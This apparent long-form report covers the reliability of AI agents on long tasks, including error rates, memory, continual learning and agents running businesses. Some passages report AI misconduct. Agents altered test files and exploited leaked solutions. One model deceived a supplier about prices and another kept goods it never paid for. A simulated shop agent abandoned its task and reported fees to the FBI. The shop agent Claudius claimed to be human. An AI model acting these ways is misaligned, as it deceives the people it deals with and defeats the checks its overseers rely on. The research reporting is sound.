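A system that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, that rises to 693 steps, though the same improvement would raise the score on a test of short questions by less than one percentage point. GPT-5's 2,176 steps correspond to about one error in 10,000 steps, and Claude 4 Sonnet's 432 to about one in 1,900. Sinha and colleagues stress that success at their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks, because an agent normally has to decide what the steps are.

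### A million steps without an error

Engineers have long built reliable machines from unreliable parts by adding redundancy. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to a language model solving the Towers of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Models that had to write out the whole solution at once almost always failed with more than five or six disks.

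Meyerson and colleagues made a separate call to the model for every move. Each call gave the model the general strategy, the current position and the last move, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. The system requested several answers and accepted one only when it had three more votes than any other. It also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because the model's error rate rose from about one in 1,000 to about one in ten when its answers were overly long.

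If a single answer is right with probability p, and there is only one wrong alternative, the probability that the right answer is first to lead by k votes is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p at 0.999 and a lead of three, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion steps, so the system completes a million steps about 99.9% of the time. With single answers, the chance would be less than one in 10⁴³⁴. Each extra vote in the required lead makes errors about a thousand times rarer, so a lead of four would be enough for a billion steps. The error rate never reaches zero, but it can fall much faster than the number of votes rises, which largely answers LeCun's argument for tasks of this kind.

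The system solved the puzzle without error, using GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason before it answers. But the puzzle suited the method unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and the division into steps, every step had exactly one right answer, and a short ordinary program could have solved it. The model's mistakes were also mostly random. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 positions, it got no position wrong both times.

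Voting fails when a model keeps making the same mistake. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found this in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two equal blocks of pieces on a line have to swap places. The models made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few they were wrong more than half the time. If a model is right 40% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes reduces its success rate to 23%. Each call received only the current position, so later calls could not detect earlier errors.

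*LEAD* addresses this problem by restoring a little context. When quick votes on a move disagree, the model works out eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and the votes come from these longer sequences. A bad move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct itself. With this method, OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle with up to 13 pieces a side, or 195 moves, while step-by-step voting failed beyond 11, or 143 moves. Different models also struggled with different moves, so combining several models might remove more of these errors.

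### A half-life for AI agents

Real projects usually lack the countable steps of a puzzle, so the research organisation METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% horizon as the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. The tasks are mostly software tasks.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying substance, with the 50% horizon as the half-life:

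P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length squares the success rate. An agent that completes one day's work half the time completes two days' work only a quarter of the time. The length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, of the 50% horizon. Such a pattern would arise if a long task consisted of many parts and failure at any one of them ruined the whole.

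GPT-5's 50% horizon was 137 minutes, so the constant-failure-rate model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. *tdko's shortform*, a series of posts on LessWrong, gives METR's figure as 25 minutes. The 95% interval is 8 to 65 minutes, so the difference could be chance. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was also shorter than predicted, at 15 minutes instead of 19.

A constant failure rate fits human results much worse. In METR's data, people succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded at 0.4% of 12-hour tasks (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, an arithmetic error), but they succeeded at more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier failures, but also noted that pooling people of different ability would produce a similar curve.

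In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted a formula with one more parameter,

P(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

in which k equals 1 if the failure rate is constant and is lower if the rate falls as the task goes on. For every AI model k was below 1, typically about 0.6, and for humans it was about 0.37. A value of 0.6 predicts an 80% horizon of 21 minutes for GPT-5, closer to METR's 25. The difference matters most for tasks much shorter or longer than the horizon.

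| Task length | Constant failure rate (k = 1) | Typical AI agent (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to it | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times as long | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Ten times as long | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Very high reliability remains hard to estimate. GPT-5's 99% horizon is two minutes under the constant rate, but seven seconds with a k of 0.6. METR does not report 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

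The average failure rate can fall as agents work even if it is constant within each task, because some tasks may be harder per minute than others. Agents tend to fail the hard tasks early, so the long tasks they complete are mostly easy ones. A falling rate therefore need not mean that an agent becomes more reliable as it works.

METR's results for GPT-5 show how much tasks of similar length differ in difficulty. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If all tasks of the same length had the same chance of success, only 3% to 7% would give the same result in all six runs, rather than the observed two thirds. The exact proportions are uncertain, since *How to game the METR plot* counted just 14 tasks of one to four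 hours in METR's original suite. But even with so few tasks, chance would hardly ever produce this many unanimous results.

A single failure rate is therefore misleading about how much retrying helps. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of succeeding at every two-hour task, it would succeed at least once in five attempts 97% of the time. But on the third of these tasks that it always failed, five more attempts would probably all fail too, for the same reason that voting could not fix the hard moves in Checkers Jumping. To complete such a task, an agent needs a different method, new information or help from a more capable model.

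## Memory, and learning after training ends

An agent can switch to a new method only if it remembers which ones have failed, and over a long project it should also get better at the work. Remembering and improving are separate abilities. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new memories of events. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while seeing it only in a mirror. His tracing improved over three days, though he never remembered having done it before.

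Most agents built on language models can look up what happened last week, but their weights don't change after training. The game-playing networks of the early 2010s could remember very little, and they too stopped learning when training ended.

### A quarter of a second

DeepMind's Atari player received only the last four frames, at 15 frames a second, so its memory lasted about a quarter of a second. If the explorer in Montezuma's Revenge walked down a corridor, found a dead end and came back, the junction could look exactly as it had before, so the network would give every action the same value. The program stored its last million steps but used them only for training.

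Adding frames soon becomes impractical, since one minute of play would make the input 225 times larger. A recurrent network instead carries a summary forward. In the simplest case, with one unit, the summary h at each step depends on the new input x and on the previous summary:

h(t) = tanh( w · h(t−1) + u · x(t) )

Here w and u are weights, and tanh squeezes the result to between −1 and 1. Such a network can in principle preserve a fact for a long time, but training it to do so is hard. If something at step 1 matters at step 101, backpropagation has to compute how a small change in the early summary would have altered the later one. It does this by multiplying 100 factors, one for each step. If every factor is 0.9, the product is about 0.00003, and the early step has almost no influence on the correction to the weights. This effect is called the vanishing gradient problem. If every factor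 is 1.1, the product is nearly 14,000 and training becomes unstable.

Sepp Hochreiter described the vanishing gradient problem in a 1991 thesis. In 1994 Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi showed that better weights alone could not remove it. To hold a fact reliably, a recurrent network has to return to the same state after small disturbances, so it must shrink small changes. That shrinking also makes the gradient vanish, so the more securely a network of this kind stores a fact, the harder it is to train it to store the right one.

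Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a way round this in 1997, long short-term memory (LSTM). It adds a memory cell c, which in the version now in general use follows the rule

c(t) = f(t) · c(t−1) + i(t) · g(t)

where g is new information, and i and f are "gates", numbers between 0 and 1 that the network calculates at each step. When the explorer picks up a key, i can rise towards 1 to store the fact. Afterwards i stays near 0, which keeps out noise, and f stays near 1, which preserves the contents. Along the cell, the gradient shrinks only by the factor f. With f at 0.999, 37% of it remains after 1,000 steps. The 1997 version in effect fixed f at 1, and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber reported learning across gaps of more than 1,000 steps, which is about a minute of an Atari game.

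Researchers had a usable form of memory, the LSTM, well before the Atari player. In 2015 Matthew Hausknecht and Peter Stone added an LSTM layer to the deep Q-network and showed it only one frame at a time. It played about as well as the original overall but no better, probably because most Atari games show nearly everything that matters on the screen. OpenAI's Dota player also relied on an LSTM.

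An LSTM has a fixed number of cells, so it has to discard information before it is clear what will matter later. A transformer can delay this because it keeps the whole text in its context window. Each new token can draw directly on any earlier one, so the gradient does not have to pass through all the steps between. However, computation grows quickly with length, because in the standard design doubling the text quadruples the number of comparisons between tokens. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens in 2020, and the largest windows in common use now hold about a million. An agent that handled 30,000 tokens a day would fill a million-token window in about a month. Before the window fills, the software usually has the model summarise the older text, which is called compaction.

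### Catastrophic forgetting

Giving a network a longer memory does not change its weights. The obvious way to make it improve with experience is to keep training it, but new training can destroy what it learned earlier.

Suppose a network with two weights sets the price of bread. The weight u is the price of any loaf and v is the extra charge for seeds, so a plain loaf costs u and a seeded loaf costs u + v. Training on plain loaves at 2 dollars gives u = 2, and v stays at 0. The network then trains only on seeded loaves at 3 dollars. Raising either weight reduces the error by the same amount, so backpropagation raises both by 0.50. The seeded loaf now has the right price, but the plain loaf costs 2.50. Both prices would be right with u = 2 and v = 1, but any two weights that add up to 3 fit the seeded loaves equally well.

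Most weights in a large network serve many tasks at once, so training it on a new task can erase almost everything it learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The usual way to avoid it is to mix old examples with new ones, as NELL did by retraining on its whole collection of beliefs. But the program then has to store and replay more data with every task it learns, as Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues point out in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016).

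Their alternative, elastic weight consolidation, protects the weights that matter most to the old task. While the network learns task B after task A, training minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) · F_i · (θ_i − θ*_i)²

L_B is the loss on the new task, θ_i is the current value of weight number i, and θ*_i is its value at the end of task A. F_i, the Fisher information, estimates how much performance on task A depends on that weight, and λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. The penalty acts like a spring pulling each weight back toward its old value, and the spring is stiffer for weights that matter more to task A.

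In the bread example, the price of a plain loaf depends on u but not on v, so the formula holds u fixed and lets v vary.

| Training on seeded loaves | Plain loaf (should cost 2.00) | Seeded loaf (should cost 3.00) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| Equal penalty on both weights (λ = 4) | 2.25 | 2.50 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 2.00 | 3.00 |

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same pattern in a network that learned to recognise handwritten digits in a series of tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently. With no penalty for changing its weights, the network forgot the earlier tasks. An equal penalty on every weight preserved them fairly well but kept the network from properly learning the next task. With elastic weight consolidation, it learned many tasks in a row with only a modest rise in errors.

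They also trained a deep Q-network on ten Atari games in turn, returning to each game several times. Each game was worth at most one point, awarded for human-level play, so the maximum total was ten. With ordinary training, the total never reached one, because the agent forgot how to play each game as it learned the next. With the penalty, it learned to play several games, though not as well as ten separate networks would have.

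Besides the penalty, the agent had a separate store of recent experience and a few weights of its own for each game. A second program identified the game on the screen, and the penalty protected a game only after 20 million frames, nearly four days of play. The formula also marked some weights as irrelevant even though disturbing them made the agent play worse. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* and confirmed that the method reduces forgetting, but it slightly slowed the learning of new tasks.

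Forgetting could affect a long-term goal as well as a skill. If the goal depended on the agent's weights, a year of training on other work might weaken it, though neither the agent nor anyone else had a reason to drop it. The goal would then fail the condition of persistence. Most developers of language models avoid this by training on a large mixture of data and then fixing the weights, so anything an agent needs to retain from its work has to be stored outside them.

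### Agents that are mostly asleep

Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that work on a user's behalf for an indefinite time and can act without a new request. Most of the time, the model is not running. When an event occurs, such as an incoming message or a scheduled time, the software starts a session. The model works in the usual loop of actions and observations, and before the session ends, it saves information about what happened. Anthropic calls each such stretch of work a run.

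Five parts surround the model: timers, memory, permissions, an inbox for events, and an outbox that delivers results to the user. The inbox is a stored list, and a separate program takes events from it. If each event started the model directly, two events arriving together could start competing runs, and a crash could lose an event.

Suppose a baker asks such an agent to have an oven installed by March. In the first run, the model writes to three suppliers, records the budget and deadline in a file, and sets a timer for Friday. On Thursday, one supplier writes that it has gone out of business. The message triggers a second run, in which the model reads its notes, finds a replacement supplier and updates the file. Siri's reminders also waited for a date, but they could only alert a person, while this agent's timer starts a model that can change the plan.

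Cloudflare hosts software agents, and its documentation page *Long-running agents* describes them as "durable identities, not always-on processes". An agent's stored data and schedules survive a restart, but anything held only in the running program's memory is lost.

Letting an agent sleep is a design choice that saves money. The Laude Institute's *Headlong* (2026), built with researchers at MIT, runs an agent that never sleeps. The agent keeps producing thoughts about whatever it picks as interesting, and it treats a message from a person as one more observation in the stream. It has no checklist unless it writes one. This gives the agent more room to direct itself, but does not show that it would choose worthwhile aims or stick to them.

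### Whether the goal is the system's own

Between runs, the baker's agent computes nothing about ovens. The project could continue from the notes if an engineer replaced the model with another company's, but it would end if someone deleted the notes and timers. The particular goal is therefore stored largely in files and schedules, while the weights supply the ability to pursue it and a general tendency to follow the instructions in the files.

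One view is that this makes the goal less the system's own. A person can change "install an oven" to "cancel the oven", and the next run will probably comply, because the model has no other memory to compare the file with. Developers value this control, and Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* says they can export an agent's memories, trace each one to a session, and roll changes back. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* quotes Anthropic's comparison with a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. One might say that the goal of such a project belongs to the employer rather than to any engineer.

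The opposing view is that people store their goals outside themselves too. Someone who keeps a diary may not think of a dentist's appointment until they read the entry, but the appointment is still theirs. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers went further in 1998. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he learns in a notebook and looks up the address there when he wants to visit a museum. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for others, so its contents count among his beliefs. By the same reasoning, the system that has the goal is the model together with its files.

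A language model agent relies on its notes more than a person relies on a diary. A person who loses a diary still remembers most of what they care about, and would be puzzled by an entry in someone else's handwriting. The agent is closer to Otto, or to Molaison. But self-direction, as defined here, depends on who forms and revises an aim, not on where the system stores it. An agent has no more part in choosing a goal that engineers train into its weights than one they type into a file. If it writes a new aim into its own notes and later revises it for good reason, it is directing itself to that extent. Keeping goals in files matters more for persistence, because a single edit can end or replace them.

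### What to write down

Notes help only if the agent records the right things, and it has to choose them before it knows what will matter. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) compares this to Kierkegaard's remark that life is understood backward but must be lived forward. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, a Chinese report on Anthropic's study, describes a test in which Claude models played Pokémon Red. The older Sonnet 3.7 recorded battles, objects and characters indiscriminately. After 10,000 steps it had 413 files, spent much of its effort searching them, and had won one badge. Fable 5 kept nine files of plans and rules it had tested, and won four badges. Opus 5.5 finished the game. The newer models are also much better in general, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the notes.

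A mistake in an agent's notes can cause repeated failures. In one game, Claude recorded the wrong location for a building, relied on the note, and repeatedly fell into the same trap. Anthropic addresses this with a process it calls dreaming, in which a model rereads the logs of past sessions while the agent is idle, then corrects and reorganises the notes. According to 杨, this process found the mistake, and the agent got past the trap. Unlike compaction, which summarises one conversation, dreaming can also compare the sessions of several agents (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

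The model also has to receive good notes when it needs them. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes a system that stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but loaded only six notes before seeing each task. It loaded the right rule on 40 of the 154 occasions when that rule was available.

### Working without a reset

Developers normally test agents one task at a time and wipe the session after each. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when the session continues, using two existing sets of tasks. In GAIA2, agents acted as personal assistants with email, a calendar and contacts, and did up to 20 tasks per session. In SWE-Bench Pro, agents tried to resolve reported issues in a software project, up to 40 per session. The researchers kept the tasks and grading unchanged so they could compare each result with the same task done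 in a fresh session.

Average scores changed little for two of the three leading models. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 stayed within 1.7 percentage points on average and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 within 0.3, while DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9. Froger and colleagues also measured consistency by running each task three or five times and calculating the share of tasks a model solved in every run. That share fell in eight of the nine combinations of model and task set. On the software tasks, GPT-5.4's average moved by only 0.2 points, but the share it solved in all three runs dropped by 7.6 points.

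An average score can fail to show such a change. An agent that always solves one task and never solves another averages 50%, as does an agent that solves each half the time. A user can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but has to check everything the second one does, because it has only a one-in-eight chance of solving a given task three times in a row.

All the models also did less work in a continuing session, writing 20% to 60% less text. On the assistant tasks, this began with the second task, long before the context window filled up. Some of the saving was sensible, since an agent that already knows a software project does not need to explore it again. But when agents reused shortcuts, they repeated the mistakes in them. One agent wrote a program to fetch contacts that stopped after 130, then reused it in later tasks. Across 1,574 runs, agents succeeded 77.2% of the time when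 their programs had a fixed limit of this kind and 86.7% of the time when the programs checked whether they had retrieved everything, though Froger and colleagues note that this is a correlation. DeepSeek's model cut its effort most on the software tasks, and it altered existing test files 542 times in continuing sessions, compared with 56 in fresh ones.

A larger context window hurt performance. When the agents could keep up to 900,000 tokens of raw history from the software tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 4.3 points lower than in fresh sessions, Opus 4.6 scored 7.1 points lower and DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 15.1 points lower. A very small window also hurt performance, because the software had to summarise so often that useful details were lost.

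What did help was training the model in long sessions. Froger and colleagues took Muse Glimmer-30B, a smaller model from Meta, and started each training run from a saved session of about 100,000 tokens, complete with earlier mistakes. The model then did six more tasks. For each task except the last, the reward was

R(i) = 0.85 · r(i) + 0.15 · (average of r over the later tasks)

where r(i) is the model's score on task i. Unlike training in the simple episodes of the early 2010s, this rewards effects that come after a task ends, so an agent can gain from leaving its files in good order. The extra term made only a small difference, however, and it looks at most five tasks ahead.

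Before this training, continuing the session lowered the model's score on the software tasks by 20.2 points. Afterwards the drop was 6.0 points, although the training had included no software tasks. Ordinary training on the same assistant tasks, one at a time, left the drop at 21.9 points. Most of the improvement came from exposure to long histories. A version trained on single tasks after the same long history did nearly as well, with a drop of 6.3 points, but wrote much more text.

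Memory can also make agents better at cheating. Froger and colleagues discarded one trial in which a setup mistake had left the correct solutions hidden in the project's records. The agents found them during the early tasks, went back for more, and reached a 100% success rate by the third task. This never happened in fresh sessions, because each reset erased the discovery.

### Notes or new weights

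Whether an agent can improve for years with fixed weights was in dispute well before these results. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Dwarkesh Patel argued that the lack of continual learning, the ability to keep improving with experience, was a major reason companies could not use language models like human employees. Patel, who had spent more than a hundred hours building tools with such models for his podcast, wrote that people are useful largely because they learn from their failures and pick up the details of a job. He compared relying on the models to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong, which would not teach anyone to play, however good the notes became.

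Nathan Lambert replied in his newsletter, Interconnects, that continual learning as Patel described it is "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He argued that if developers gave a model the relevant history, such as all past articles with their performance figures, it could make good suggestions without any change to its weights. Lambert agreed that the models of the time could not solve the problem without such memory features. Epoch AI, a research organisation, also sees long contexts as a route to continual learning, and notes that context windows had been growing thirtyfold a year.

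The heads of AI companies disagreed too. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, shared Patel's view. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was easier than it looked.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel also pointed out that developers were paying for practice environments that teach models to use web browsers and spreadsheets. He argued that this would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do. The argument is suggestive but not decisive, since teaching a common skill once may be more efficient than having every copy learn it separately.

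Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested how much agents learn from experience. In one of their six areas, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure labels, and scores higher the fewer searches it needs. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. To separate learning from general ability, they ran each system with and without its memory of earlier questions and calculated

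gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 25%.

The best average gain was 25.4%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context window. The same model with a notepad gained 18.2%. Agents often persisted in early mistakes even after feedback revealed them. These results support Patel's view that notes were a poor substitute for learning. But Asawa and colleagues did not test any system that changes its weights, so the results do not show whether weight changes would have done better.

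They found that full histories worked best, whereas Froger and colleagues found that very long ones hurt performance. The results probably differ because the database questions all depended on the same hidden facts, so the history was full of useful evidence. Froger and colleagues used tasks that an agent could solve independently of each other, and much of a 900,000-token history was irrelevant to the next task.

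Newer models use notes better. According to 杨, Sonnet 4.6 filled its notes on the database questions with untested guesses, while Opus 5 was the first Claude model to record rules it had checked, along with past answers and warnings about traps. This favours Lambert's side of the dispute, though the skill of taking good notes came from new training at Anthropic and not from the agents' own experience.

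Research on changing the weights has also advanced. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, its graded answers and the means to run itself. Without the usual training procedure, the model worked out where it was going wrong and edited its weights, which raised its accuracy on 490 new problems by 6.6 percentage points. Its accuracy never fell over its first eight such sessions. The smallest model in the same family, with 2 billion weights, made no edits. The larger model's results show that a model can make lasting improvements to itself, at least where somebody can grade its answers. The baker's agent rarely gets such clear feedback and may wait months to learn whether it chose the right oven.

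*Infinite-Parameter LLMs* (Hernández-Lobato, 2026) proposes a design for learning from ordinary use. It keeps a shared network fixed, so that network cannot forget. A second network turns what a user says into a small adjustment to the shared network's weights, and keeps revising that adjustment during the session. Chan's 2026 conference talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, explores a way to combine the two approaches. A model that can tell from its context which task it is doing may be able to limit its weight changes to that task, much as Kirkpatrick and colleagues' agent first had to recognise which game it was playing.

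*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that lasting changes to the weights may be closer than most people assume, and that they would undermine safety research that assumes fixed weights. Chan similarly points out that testing a model before release covers only the version that exists that day. Such changes would also move an agent's goals from notes, which a person can read and correct, into the network's weights, where nobody can yet read them reliably.

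## What happens when agents run for weeks or months

An agent that keeps its goal in notes can pursue it for weeks only if it keeps reading the notes correctly and acting on them. Several groups have tested this by putting an agent in charge of a small business. Each task is easy, so a failure usually means that the agent lost track of the work. The bank balance is a simple measure of how well the agent did.

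### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave a language model $500 and a simulated vending machine. The agent had to find wholesalers, order stock by email, get the machine refilled, set prices and pay a $2 daily fee. Another model wrote the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculated each day's sales from prices, weather and the day of the week. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and typically used about 25 million tokens. The agent saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history but could store unlimited notes.

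The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs. A person who did the task once, for five hours, ended with $844. But in its worst run Claude sold nothing and finished with $476, and on average every model stopped selling before its run ended.

Most breakdowns began when an agent read a delivery date in a supplier's email and, on that morning, treated the goods as already delivered. It ordered a refill and got an error message. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. In its shortest run, Claude instead declared that the business had failed and was closing. It then reported the $2 fee still leaving its account to the FBI as a financial crime. When the software told it to continue its mission, it replied that the business was dead. After a similar mistake, OpenAI's o3-mini began describing its commands in sentences instead of issuing them,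 and did nothing useful for about 1,300 messages. A few runs recovered, including one in which Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash eventually noticed the date on an old delivery email.

Claude's behaviour in that run fits Cohen and Levesque's definition of a persistent goal, since it gave up only after it came to believe success was impossible. The belief was absurd, but the definition doesn't require beliefs to be reasonable. An agent that runs for months therefore needs both commitment to its project and an accurate picture of how the project is going.

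Backlund and Petersson also checked whether the breakdowns coincided with a full context window. For each of nine models, they compared the average day the window filled with the average day sales stopped. Claude 3.5 Sonnet filled its window by day 51 but kept selling until day 102. The smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling on day 8, before its window filled on day 32. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two days was only 0.167. In a separate test, GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger window than with a smaller one. Backlund and Petersson concluded that a growing input could not fully explain the breakdowns.

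That correlation depends heavily on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro. Without it, the correlation is about 0.81 across the other eight, and Gemini's average and worst results are identical, as they would be if its figures came from a single run. Seven of the nine models also stopped selling after the window had filled and their oldest messages had begun to drop out of view, so lost information may well have contributed. The logs are better evidence for the conclusion because they show errors such as misreading a delivery date, which is not a failure of memory.

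### A full year of trading

*Vending-Bench 2*, from Backlund and Petersson's company Andon Labs, runs for a simulated year and scores the agent on its final bank balance. Suppliers can now cheat or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and customers can demand refunds. The agent has better tools for taking notes and setting reminders. It needs 3,000 to 6,000 messages to complete the year.

The table combines that leaderboard with two later reports, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

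| Model | Balance after one simulated year, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

In the 2025 experiment, every model became much less active after about 120 days. Andon Labs reports that the leading models now use their tools at a steady rate all year. This is the clearest evidence that persistence has improved. The models could still make much better business decisions, since Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy would earn roughly $63,000 in the year.

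Fable 5.2's result shows a weakness of simulations. According to 新智元, the model knew it was taking a test and recalled from the original paper how the sales formula worked. When a supplier went bankrupt or a customer complained, it suspected a trick. It placed small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and paid 40% more than necessary for its goods. Andon Labs thinks caution explains only part of the low score. Still, a model that suspects a trick in every setback may behave quite differently in a real shop, with better or worse results.

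A high balance also doesn't show how the agent earned it. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had actually paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its old prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. Both models pursued the goal of making money for a year while ignoring ordinary limits that an employer would expect them to follow.

### Shops with real customers

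In the spring of 2025, Anthropic had a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claudius lost money, claimed at one point to be a human in a blue blazer, and sold tungsten cubes far below cost after employees talked it into doing so. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, although Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products.

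One of Claudius's lapses was a failure to persist with a decision. An employee asked why the shop gave discounts to Anthropic staff when they were nearly all of its customers. Claudius accepted the point and announced that it would end the discounts, but within days it was offering them again, although the reason for ending them had not changed.

The second phase, which Anthropic described that December, used newer models, added software for keeping track of customers, and extended the business to New York and London. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2026) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the phase went on. Anthropic changed the models and the set-up together, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the improvement. Anthropic found that making Claudius follow fixed procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price, helped a good deal. An AI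 "chief executive", meant to keep Claudius to its targets, helped less. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that legal problems and manipulation by customers continued.

Reporters bankrupted a similar machine at the *Wall Street Journal* by persuading it to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). A journalist trying to break a shop is a harsher test than most customers, but an agent with a standing goal would have to deal with such people for as long as it ran, and a single successful manipulation could ruin it.

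Andon Labs has since tried larger businesses. In mid-April 2026 it put a Gemini agent called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm, with a budget of $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff and got permits for outdoor seating. By 12 May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000. Some of that spending was the normal cost of opening a café, but Mona had also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs said Mona forgot old orders once they dropped out of its context window. Memory limits may therefore matter more in a real café than they appeared to in the simulation.

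Luna, an agent based on Claude models, runs a shop called Andon Market in San Francisco. In August 2026 it recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a lateness policy, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent forgot it and needed a reminder. People reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026), which also notes that such agents struggle to act without being prompted.

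### The AI Village

AI Digest, a project that explains AI to the public, started the AI Village in April 2025. It gave several models from different companies a computer each and a shared group chat, ran them for a few hours a day, and let anyone watch. The first goal was to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as possible. The agents raised roughly $2,000 in about a month. The next goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. The agents spent hours on a list of contacts that did not exist, but with a human volunteer's help they eventually brought 23 people to a park in San Francisco.

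An invented contact list is harder to correct when agents work as a group than when one works alone. Once it appears in the shared chat, the other agents treat it as fact, and each message about it makes it look better established. Still, the agents kept to a goal for weeks, even though each day's session ended after a few hours.

AI Digest set most of the agents' goals. One week it told them to pick their own, which partly tested self-direction, but choosing a goal on request is different from forming one unasked. The agents moved on to the next goal when AI Digest supplied it.

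### Measuring goal drift

Claudius's return to discounts looks like goal drift, in which an agent gradually departs from the goal it was given. Drift can be harder to notice than a breakdown because the agent keeps working smoothly. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, measured drift in a simulated stock-trading job. They gave the agent a goal in its instructions, then put the agent under one of two kinds of pressure. In some runs, messages urged it towards a competing goal. In others, it first had to pursue a different goal as a step towards its own, and the researchers tested whether it would switch back.

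The drift score compares the agent's choices with a neutral baseline. Suppose an agent is told to favour companies with low emissions. Left alone, it puts 90% of its money into them, but only 60% after a series of messages about profit. In simplified form, its drift is 30 percentage points. The baseline distinguishes drift from incompetence, where an agent invests badly from the start. An agent may also drift by doing nothing, for example by keeping shares that its original goal would require it to sell.

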